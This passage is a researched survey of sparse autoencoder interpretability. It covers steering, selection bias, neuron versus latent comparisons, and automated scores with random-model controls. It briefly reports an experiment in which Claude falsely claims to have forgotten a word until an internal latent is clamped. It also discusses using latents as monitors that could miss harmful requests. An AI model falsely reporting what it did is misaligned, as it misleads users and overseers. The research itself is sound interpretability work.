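Golden Gate Claude is weaker evidence of control. Anthropic described the method as "a precise, surgical change" and contrasted it with telling the model to pretend to be a bridge or training it further. The change was narrow in that it altered the model's activations along a single direction, but its effects were broad and spoiled answers on unrelated subjects. A written instruction could also make a chatbot talk constantly about a bridge, so the replies alone don't show that steering works better than prompting. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) called Anthropic's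 early steering experiments "qualitative", and researchers later tested steering against prompting on benchmarks.

Clamping a latent to ten times its maximum also makes it hard to infer what the latent does in ordinary use, because it puts the model in a state that normal text never produces. Removing a latent where it is naturally active, as Bricken and colleagues did with a latent for Arabic script, is a better test of whether the model relies on it.

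### The arithmetic of selection

The largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues has 34 million latents, of which about 12 million are not dead. If only 5% of these live latents were clean, there would still be about 600,000 good examples to show. Even if just one in a million were clean, there would be about a dozen to choose from.

Researchers cannot tell a good dictionary from a poor one by looking at latents they selected for being clean, because those latents would look equally good in both. They can learn more from a random sample. If 95% of a dictionary's latents were clean, four random latents would all be clean about 81% of the time. If 5% were clean, this would happen once in 160,000 tries.

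SAE researchers were aware of the problem. In a 2024 April Fools' post, some of them presented a supposedly random selection of latents. One fired on events that *The Simpsons* had predicted, and another fired in a pattern that spelled "let me out of the box" in Morse code. A third responded to criticism of criticism of criticism of effective altruism, a movement popular among AI safety researchers.

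The real papers did include evidence that avoids this kind of selection. Templeton and colleagues compared random samples of 50 and 100 latents with equally large samples of neurons. The latents were more interpretable on average, as in the ratings Bricken and colleagues collected in 2023. These comparisons give evidence of how interpretable a typical latent is, which the Golden Gate Bridge latent alone cannot establish.

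Starting with a list of concepts is another way to avoid selecting only good latents. Claude 3 Sonnet can name all the London boroughs, so Templeton and colleagues checked how many had a latent of their own. They gave the model a prompt about each borough, took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had a language model describe them. A person then judged whether any description singled out the borough. In the largest dictionary, about 60% of the boroughs had such a description. This result is more informative than a list of boroughs with good latents because it includes the failures.

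The same kind of test suggests that a famous landmark is a favourable example. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the chance of finding a latent for a concept depended strongly on how often the word appeared in a stand-in for the SAE's training data. The researchers estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Korznikov and colleagues later found a similar bias towards common features in artificial data. An SAE with no dedicated latent for a concept may still identify it through a combination of broader latents. New York City, for instance, could be identified by latents for large cities, cities that are not capitals, and places in New York State.

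### Why the strongest examples mislead

Researchers knew before these SAE papers that top-activating examples can mislead. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) documented the problem in BERT, an earlier language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They sorted sentences by how strongly each one activated a neuron in the model's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia opened with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described a character taking out an object, such as a business card from a pocket. Each dataset suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings were unrelated.

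To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top-activating sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons (80%) and 27 of 33 sets for randomly chosen directions (82%), but in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences (14%). Across four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

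There is no reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept, yet its top sentences shared a pattern about as often as a neuron's did. Bolukbasi and colleagues traced this mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences farthest along any direction are therefore likely to be near one another, and so similar. They can share a pattern even if the direction doesn't represent it, and the same direction may produce a different pattern in another dataset.

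The Anthropic latents were less exposed to this illusion. Both papers used The Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, and both showed examples from lower activation levels. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a study of neurons that promote particular next words, argues that consistent behaviour means more on such varied data. It also warns that the illusion could persist if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text, because the top examples might then all be of that kind.

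Even within a single dataset, a latent's top examples can miss a second meaning that appears only in its weak activations. In an invented example, a latent has a value of 8 on 1,000 tokens about bridges and 1 on 9,000 tokens about parking. The top twenty examples are all about bridges, although 90% of the tokens that activate the latent are about parking.

Bricken and colleagues responded to this kind of worry by arguing that strong activations matter more because they have a larger effect on the output. When they weighted the Arabic latent's activations by strength, most of the total came from Arabic script. Weighting helps less in the invented example, where bridges contribute 8,000 and parking contributes 9,000. The argument also works best for a one-layer model, where a latent's effect is nearly proportional to its activation. They acknowledged that they had no watertight argument for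 larger models.

Activating examples, whether strong or weak, cannot show which cases a latent misses, because the latent fired on every example. This would matter if someone used a latent as an alarm. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, found latents for discussions of biological weapons. An alarm built on one of them would need to catch requests phrased in unfamiliar ways, and a page of correct detections does not show how many of those requests it would miss.

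### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, about two weeks before *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper listed predictions for what Anthropic's next SAE paper would contain. The list is preserved in a question on the prediction market site Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. Casper later judged that the paper had fulfilled the first three predictions and none of the others.

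| Prediction | Probability | Fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| People inspect what activates latents and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes |
| Researchers pick readable latents and turn them up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning a model through its latents, with better results than standard methods | 20% | No |
| Using an SAE to suppress abilities that its training data did not cover | 20% | No |
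| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data did cover | 25% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that the training data did not cover | 5% | No |
| Detecting unusual inputs by their high reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| Making a model more robust by training it with disturbed latents | 10% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits, not ones chosen by studying latents | 5% | No |

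Casper's scoring rule gives 1 − p for a prediction that comes true and −p for one that does not, where p is the prediction's probability. The total is therefore the number of predictions that came true minus the number expected. Three predictions came true and the probabilities add up to 3.74, so the paper scored 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of expectations.

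The score is less damning than it sounds, because Casper had considered each of the last seven results unlikely. The single most likely outcome was therefore that the first three would happen and the rest would not. If the ten events were independent, Casper's own probabilities gave this exact outcome about a one in four chance. The pattern is more informative than the total, because the paper did what earlier interpretability papers had done and nothing on the list that would have shown an advantage over other methods. A Manifold market on whether at least eight of the ten would happen by 26 May 2025, for a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet, resolved to "no". Eight was a demanding threshold, and the result doesn't show how many of the ten had happened.

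Casper praised the paper's experiments but objected to what they left out, and he described the recent approach as "streetlight demos" and cherry-picked proofs of concept. The term refers to the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Casper also complained that the paper did not mention earlier work on interpretability illusions, such as Bolukbasi and colleagues', although its methods seemed vulnerable to them.

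One of Casper's complaints was that the researchers had not chosen their edits in advance. Casper wanted them to take an existing list of changes from research on model editing and try to make those changes with an SAE. The paper's study of deception shows why choosing the edits first matters. When a user asks Claude to forget a word, it claims to have done so, although it can't. The researchers looked at which latents were active just before the reply, noticed one for inner conflict, and clamped it to twice its maximum. The model then revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. The discovery is interesting, but it doesn't show how often an SAE would contain a suitable latent for a fault someone else had chosen.

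Casper also complained that the paper did not compare its edits with a baseline, such as fine-tuning or other steering methods. Templeton and colleagues had made only the small comparison with simple probes described earlier. Steering with the probes' directions (the difference between average activations with and without a concept) worked about as well as steering with the latents for two concepts and failed for five. But they had chosen seven cases in which steering with the latent had already succeeded, so the comparison could only show the latents doing as well as the probes or better. They noted that other methods might do as well or better with more examples. Casper accepted that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an SAE needs so much computing power before it can be used for editing.

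Some readers thought the criticism too harsh, because it was important to learn whether SAEs would work on a large model at all. Templeton and colleagues had presented this as their main question, since many researchers had doubted that the method would scale beyond small models. People outside Anthropic could test SAEs against baselines on open models, but they had no access to the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. A few well-tested latents were enough to show that the method had not failed at that size.

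Others pointed out that the researchers had never said interpretability was solved. Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work did not show any latent to be useful for safety. Casper agreed that they had been open about what remained to be done, but thought that broad statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" encouraged the public to believe otherwise. That statement is true of some latents, but it is much harder to establish that it is true of most. The researchers kept it when they posted a new version of the paper in May 2026. They also added a warning to the abstract that their set of latents was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to tell whether it captured the model's computations.

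## Comparisons with the model's own neurons

Training a dictionary is worthwhile only if its latents are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. In 2023 much of the field thought that single neurons responded to too many unrelated things to be studied one at a time, and two comparisons published that autumn seemed to confirm that latents were easier to interpret. In late 2026 researchers at Anthropic and at Goodfire, an interpretability company, re-examined neurons using newer models and better tools, and found them much more interpretable than the earlier work had suggested.

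### The ratings of 2023

Bricken and colleagues first checked that their latent for Arabic script was not just a copy of a single neuron. Of the 512 neurons in their one-layer model, only one had any Arabic script among its twenty strongest examples, and it had just one such example. The latent's direction combined many neurons, 27 of them with coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude. The neuron that most closely tracked the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic making up a small part.

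A person then rated randomly chosen latents and neurons, across weak and strong activations, without knowing which were which. Both were scored out of 14 on the same rubric, which covered confidence in the explanation, how well the activations and effects on the output fitted it, and how specific it was. The median latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. These controls make this the most careful of the early comparisons, but it covered only one very small model.

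Cunningham and colleagues used automated interpretability scores instead of human ratings. GPT-4 described each unit from five fragments of text on which it fired strongly, and GPT-3.5 predicted the unit's activations on ten others, half chosen for strong activations and half at random. The researchers scored 150 latents from the residual stream, along with equal numbers of random directions, directions from two older statistical methods (PCA and ICA), and the residual stream's own coordinates.

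The latents scored highest by a wide margin in the early layers. By layer 4 ICA scored as well as they did, and in the final layer the latents had almost no advantage. When the researchers scored the units on random fragments only, all the scores fell, but the latents still scored highest, especially in early layers.

Cunningham and colleagues wrote that latents are more interpretable than neurons, but the neurons in this comparison were coordinates of the residual stream, which are not neurons in the usual sense. A neuron passes through a nonlinear function such as a ReLU, which is a reason to expect it to have a meaning of its own, whereas the residual stream is only a running sum. The researchers acknowledge that there is little reason to expect features to line up with its coordinates, and the coordinates scored no better than random directions. In an appendix, they compare latents with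 real MLP neurons and describe the outcome as a "mixed success". Many latents were more readable than the neurons, but many others never fired. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score.

The neurons of larger models also had a poor reputation because of a 2023 OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in a version of GPT-2. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the descriptions captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple meaning or that the tool failed to find one. Cunningham and colleagues noted that language models sometimes missed patterns involving the previous or next token. Their procedure never showed the describing model how a unit affected the output, although they thought this effect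 was often the best way to explain units in late layers.

### What a neuron responds to and what it writes

An MLP neuron reads from the residual stream and writes back to it. Its input weights determine which text makes it fire. Its output weights form a fixed vector w, which the neuron multiplies by its activation a and adds to the stream. The contribution of the whole layer is the sum over its neurons:

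m = Σ a_i w_i

However varied the texts that activate a neuron, it always pushes the residual stream along the same line. In many current models it can push in either direction, because the activation is the product of two numbers, called the gate and the up value:

a = SiLU(gate) × up

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. A neuron with a gate of 3 and an up value of −2 has an activation of about −5.7, so it writes −5.7w. Researchers call the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles, and each can serve a separate function.

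A neuron can therefore respond to unrelated inputs and still add only one thing to the model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that adds the token "John" both when the question is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A reader who saw only the texts that activate this neuron would probably call it polysemantic. An existing automated description of when it fires does not mention John.

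Shone and Dunlap examined neurons' outputs with the J-lens, which translates a vector inside the model into the tokens it makes more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because the figure describes only their outputs. The remaining outputs may not each have a clear single meaning.

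Shone and Dunlap tested two further objections to studying neurons. The first was that the model might represent the same concept differently in different layers, which would make it hard to relate neurons across layers. They found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the model. The second was that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a distributed fact can still be interpretable.

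Whether a neuron's inputs or its output matter more depends on the use. To detect harmful requests, someone needs a neuron that fires on those requests and little else. By that standard, the John neuron would make a poor detector for either of its subjects. Steering a model requires a vector with a predictable effect, whatever normally activates the neuron.

The tests in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) fit this distinction. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons by their top examples, automated descriptions and J-lens readings, without labelled data. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. The classifiers' advantage may come partly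 from their labels, not only from the mixed inputs of neurons.

These results weaken the argument that SAEs are worth training because they need no labels, since neurons need no labels either and require no extra training. An SAE still offers many more candidate features, and may include some for concepts that no neuron matches well.

### The famous examples re-examined

The earliest evidence for tangled neurons came from InceptionV1, which researchers used as a test case before language models. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata had helped to produce much of it, working with Chris Olah on the InceptionV1 studies, and had started OpenAI's project on describing neurons.

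One influential example was a circuit in which a car detector appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and Olah had taken this to mean that the network stored "car" in unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neurons combine the dog neurons to get the car back, as that interpretation requires. It was the only such circuit the two had published, and Cammarata knows of none from anyone else.

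The last layer of InceptionV1 had been another reason for pessimism, since almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced the original network to mix unrelated concepts, the new one should have mixed them too, because it was the same size. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for particular kinds, but these neurons did not combine unrelated things.

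Cammarata's alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new uses that are each related to an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first and last uses look unrelated to anyone who has not seen the middle one. Another neuron responded to the *Titanic* and also seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In many of those cases it was detecting that the next word was "boat", which the analysis tool had missed because it covered only earlier text.

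From preliminary audits, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a current language model, have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on how far down the range of activations one looks and on what counts as one job, for instance whether similar idioms in two languages are one job or two. The neuron that best matched Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent can be interpreted in either way. It fires on several non-English languages, which they explained as superposition, since languages rarely occur together and so can share a neuron with little interference. Cammarata's account would allow "non-English text" as a single broad concept. It is harder to find one concept behind another neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model, which fires on both academic citations and Korean text.

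Other work on image classifiers is less favourable to neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs split some of the original network's polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts and revealed curve detectors that researchers had not identified among the neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, an older classifier, gave less complete and less understandable explanations than the principal components of its activations. Cammarata's retrained network may show that messy neurons are avoidable, but researchers studying an existing model have to work with the neurons it has.

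### How many neurons a model needs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In every layer, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. In a model with a loss of 2.0, the loss would rise to 2.058, lowering the probability of the correct next token by about 6% on average.

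SAEs usually lose more than this. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of Pythia-70M with their SAE's reconstruction, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose from 25 to 40, a rise in loss of about 15%. The models being compared are very different, and this SAE was an early one. Still, the strongest neurons keep their exact values when the others are set to zero, whereas an SAE only approximates the activations.

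A small set of active neurons is easier to study only if people can say what each one does. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later neurons used its output, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but the researchers acknowledged that some neurons are polysemantic.

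They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

- A judge model used a description to tell whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- A model predicted a neuron's strong activations from its description. Putting the predicted values back after removing the neuron repaired 73% of the damage that the researchers considered repairable.
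- Agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy to pass, since a vague description such as "legal language" would separate most contracts from random text. The second is harder, although it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues justify this restriction by arguing that neurons have most of their effect at the extremes, roughly the top and bottom 3% of their values. Bricken and colleagues had used a similar argument to discount the weak activations of their Arabic latent.

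The group inneratom-ai, posting on the forum LessWrong, soon questioned whether the sparsity result was general. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, the share of neurons kept fell as models grew, but the number rose. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

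The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer for each token. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 latents per token at one layer, but they lost considerable information. Explaining a prediction completely would mean reading far more neurons than latents, even if every neuron had one clear meaning.

inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8% figure for Goodfire's model depends on what one counts. The model has a shared expert that is active on every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. Once those neurons are included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When the group ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

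The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. The strongest activations of expert neurons fell on unusually few distinct tokens, but only when the group measured them on tokens the router had sent to that expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. The group had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

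### How far the 2023 comparisons hold up

Cammarata is right that researchers drew broad conclusions from a few striking neurons and one circuit. Bricken and colleagues avoided this weakness in their blinded ratings by using a random sample. The rater also saw the full range of activations for both latents and neurons, so selective attention to strong activations cannot explain why latents were rated easier to interpret. That finding still stands for the one-layer model they studied.

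The rubric favoured units with recognisable inputs. Raters could give credit for a unit's effects on the output only if those effects matched an explanation, and a rater who saw no pattern in the inputs would have had no explanation. A neuron like the one for "John" might have scored 0. It is unknown how many of the 512 neurons were like this, and a one-layer model has no later neurons that could use their output.

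The automated comparisons depended more on their tools. OpenAI's 1.7% figure reflected GPT-4's descriptions as well as GPT-2's neurons, and the main comparison by Cunningham and colleagues did not involve MLP neurons at all. Neither could justify the conclusion that neurons in large language models are unreadable. Templeton and colleagues had found some direct evidence in a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet, where random latents were more interpretable on average than random neurons. But that result is only relative, and neurons could be less interpretable than latents and still be readable enough to study.

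The residual stream may mix concepts together even if most MLP neurons do not. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to have overlapping directions in the stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among the neurons. Linsefors gives two reasons: overlap in both places would cause too much interference, and a method for splitting a model's weights into separate parts found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. If Linsefors is right, an SAE trained on the residual stream could still separate concepts that the stream's coordinates mix together, while an SAE trained on MLP activations would have less to separate.

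The results could also depend on the choice of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that one neuron can seem to have a different meaning in each dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raised a related concern about Goodfire's results, that an explanation that works on familiar text may fail in the unanticipated situations where researchers most want interpretability. testingthewaters proposed testing neurons on random words, system prompts, attempts to bypass safety training, patterns the model must learn from the prompt, and "glitch tokens", which are rare tokens that make models behave strangely. Another proposal was to check whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour any better than reading the prompt does. The same tests would be just as informative for SAE latents.

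Cammarata's 90% figure remains the most contested claim, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to check it. Repeating the 2023 ratings on a current model, with randomly chosen neurons and latents from the same layer, would show more directly whether a dictionary still makes the model easier to interpret.

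## Automated scores and random controls

People can rate only a few hundred latents by hand, as Bricken and colleagues did in 2023. Within two years researchers were comparing hundreds of SAEs, each with thousands of latents, so they needed scores that a computer could produce quickly. When Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, they required every test to finish within one to two hours per SAE.

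The auto-interp score, explained variance and "loss recovered" became standard scores. Papers that proposed new SAE designs relied mainly on how well the SAE reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues noted that these papers' results on interpretability "often remain inconclusive or secondary". An SAE can score high on all three measures even if its latents are of little use for understanding the model.

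### How an auto-interp score works

Korznikov and colleagues followed a typical procedure:

1. They picked 200 latents at random, leaving out those that almost never fire.
2. For each latent, they collected up to 15 of the passages that activate it most strongly and had GPT-4o-mini write a short description, such as "math expressions".
3. They assembled 100 test passages. The latent fires on 50 of them, at varying strengths, and does not fire on the other 50, which are random text.
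4. They gave the description to a second GPT-4o-mini, which judged for each passage whether the latent would fire.

The score is the share of correct judgements, so guessing gives about 0.5. OpenAI's 2023 project on GPT-2's neurons used a more demanding test, in which a model predicts the strength of each activation and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Most researchers now use yes-or-no tests, which are cheaper to run. In one of these, called "fuzzing", some tokens in a passage are marked, and the model judges whether those tokens activate the latent.

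Random passages make the test easy. Suppose a latent fires only on clauses about ending a lease, which occur in one passage in 1,000, and its description is "legal language", which fits 4% of all passages. The judge will accept all 50 activating passages and wrongly accept about two of the 50 random ones, for a score of 0.98. But in ordinary text, the latent fires on only one in 40 of the passages that fit the description. The score would be much lower if the random passages were replaced with legal texts that don't activate the latent.

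Latents that fire on a single token are even easier to score, because "fires on the word 'file'" is a complete description that any language model can apply. They also provide the least information about what the model computes, since a researcher could find the word "file" by searching the text.

### Averages that hide the busiest latents

Researchers usually report the average score of randomly chosen latents, which gives a latent that fires once in a million tokens the same weight as one that fires on every second token. Smith and colleagues used an imaginary SAE to show how this average can mislead. Most of its latents each represent one two-token phrase, while a few dense latents, one for each dimension of the activations, do all the reconstruction.

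Suppose the activations have 10 dimensions and the SAE has 1,000 latents. Of these, 990 each fire on one token in 10,000 and have a score of 0.9. The other 10 fire on every token and have a score of 0. The uniform average is 990 × 0.9 / 1,000, or 0.89, which looks excellent. The alternative is to weight each latent's score s_i by its firing frequency f_i:

weighted average = Σ f_i s_i / Σ f_i

The rare latents together fire 0.099 times per token and the dense ones 10 times, so the weighted average is 0.089 / 10.099, or about 0.01. A researcher who looked at the latents active on a random token would almost always see only unreadable ones.

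This SAE is easy to detect because it has as many active latents per token as there are dimensions. A milder case would go unnoticed. In a dictionary of 100,000 latents with an average of 100 active per token, 60 unreadable latents that each fire on half of all tokens lower the uniform average by less than 0.001 but account for 30% of all activity. The usual sparsity penalties do not prevent this because they control only the average number of active latents, known as L0, and not how evenly activity is spread across latents.

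Real SAEs have the same problem to some degree. Smith and colleagues found that latents in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs often fired on a large share of tokens and seemed uninterpretable, and that in the SAEs they examined closely, interpretability fell as firing frequency rose. When they compared different SAEs, the weighted average of interpretability fell in nearly all of them as more latents were active at once, while the uniform average showed no clear pattern. They then changed the penalty to discourage very frequent latents, which removed most of them but made reconstruction slightly worse. They were unsure whether this was an improvement, because the dense latents might represent something real that nobody yet understands, or might have split into several equally uninterpretable ones.

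### Explained variance and loss recovered

Explained variance compares an SAE's errors with those of a trivial alternative that always outputs the average activation:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x′‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average. Since a denser SAE can reconstruct activations more accurately, researchers compare explained variance between SAEs with the same L0. High explained variance does not guarantee good latents, as the artificial data described earlier showed. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an unlimited dictionary with one latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active latent, but its latents would just be a list of the activations.

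Loss recovered measures the effect on the model's predictions. Researchers run the model with the SAE's copy in place of the real activations, and again with the activations set to zero:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Loss recovered is (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀), where H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the SAE inserted, and H₀ is its loss with a whole layer of the residual stream set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.5 and 12.0, loss recovered is (2.5 − 12) / (2 − 12), or 95%. The figure is high mainly because zeroing the layer damages the model so badly that almost any replacement is a great improvement. A rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.5 lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 39% on average.

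The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq proposed a more informative measure, the computing power needed to train a model from scratch to the same loss. Loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a large drop in compute. If, for illustration, each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.25, the SAE with 95% loss recovered would raise the model's loss to that of a model trained with 1% of the compute. Bushnaq estimated from published scaling curves that inserting a leading SAE at one layer usually raised the loss as much as cutting the model's training compute by more than 90%, and sometimes by more than 99%. The best result Bushnaq knew of was the roughly tenfold reduction for GPT-4 mentioned earlier. Studying a circuit that spans several layers requires several SAEs at once, which could degrade the model further.

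Bushnaq's figures for most SAEs were rough because papers rarely reported enough to make the conversion, which also requires reliable scaling curves for the model. An SAE that loses this much can still be useful for finding patterns, but the losses are hard to reconcile with the claim that latents are the units the model computes with.

### SAEs trained on random models

Interpretability scores also need a comparison, such as the score of an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a version of their one-layer transformer with random weights. Many of its latents fired on single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not make sense of them. They concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure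 than the text alone would produce. Automated scores also differed clearly between the two models.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with four altered versions:

- **All weights random.** They redrew every weight at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix.
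- **Random except for the embeddings.** They kept the trained vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output and redrew everything else.
- **Untrained.** They used the model as it was before its first training step.
- **Noise.** They kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input vector with fresh random noise every time the token occurred.

The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream with 32 active latents per token and sampled 100 latents from each. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and acted as the judge in the fuzzing test. They scored the results by AUROC, the probability that the judge ranks a correct example above an incorrect one. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the noise version were near 0.5, which is chance level. Explained variance was also often similar for the trained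 and randomised versions. The gap between these two versions was wider in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' clearer result for a one-layer model.

The noise version suggests that the high scores come from latents for individual tokens. In a random network each token still has its own fixed input vector, so an SAE can find these latents, which are easy to describe. In the noise version the same token has a different vector each time, so the SAE has nothing consistent to find. Heap and colleagues considered whether a random network could produce such latents by preserving sparse structure already in the text or by creating more. Their toy models gave some support to both explanations.

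To see whether the latents themselves differed, the researchers measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ p_t log p_t

Here p_t is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it was generally lower and did not show this rise. The SAEs had therefore learned different kinds of latents in trained and random models, but the auto-interp score did not reflect this difference.

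The chess and Othello study described earlier had found a large gap in scores between trained and random models. The scores depended on the position of the pieces, which a model has to work out from many moves, so latents for individual tokens could not score well. A random control is most informative when a high score depends on something the network must learn to compute.

### SAEs with random parts

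Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. Alongside each ordinary SAE, they trained three controls with the same data and settings. In the first, the latents' directions were random and fixed, but the encoder could still learn when each latent should fire. In the second, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so training could change only the directions and the firing thresholds.

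Their headline comparison used the BatchTopK design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. The partly random SAEs reached an auto-interp score of 0.87, against 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. The other results were:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Fixed random directions | Nearly random directions | Fixed random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
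| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The second measure, sparse probing, picks the latent that best separates examples with and without a labelled concept, such as a profession, and measures its accuracy. Causal editing uses a test called RAVEL. Researchers might copy some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to try to make the model say that Paris is in Japan, then check that it still says people in Paris speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at leaving the others alone.

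No single control matched the ordinary SAE on everything. Fixed random directions came closest on probing (0.69) but did badly on editing, whereas nearly random directions matched the ordinary SAE on editing (0.73) but fell further behind on probing. The controls were also only partly random. The researchers drew the fixed directions in the table to match the spread of real activations, and they fully trained the accompanying encoder.

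The "nearly random" latents still had room to learn. A latent with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so these latents could come far closer to a real feature than they would by chance. Korznikov and colleagues also tested stricter limits. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, which caps the similarity to such a feature at about 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Most of the performance evidently did not depend on the looser limit.

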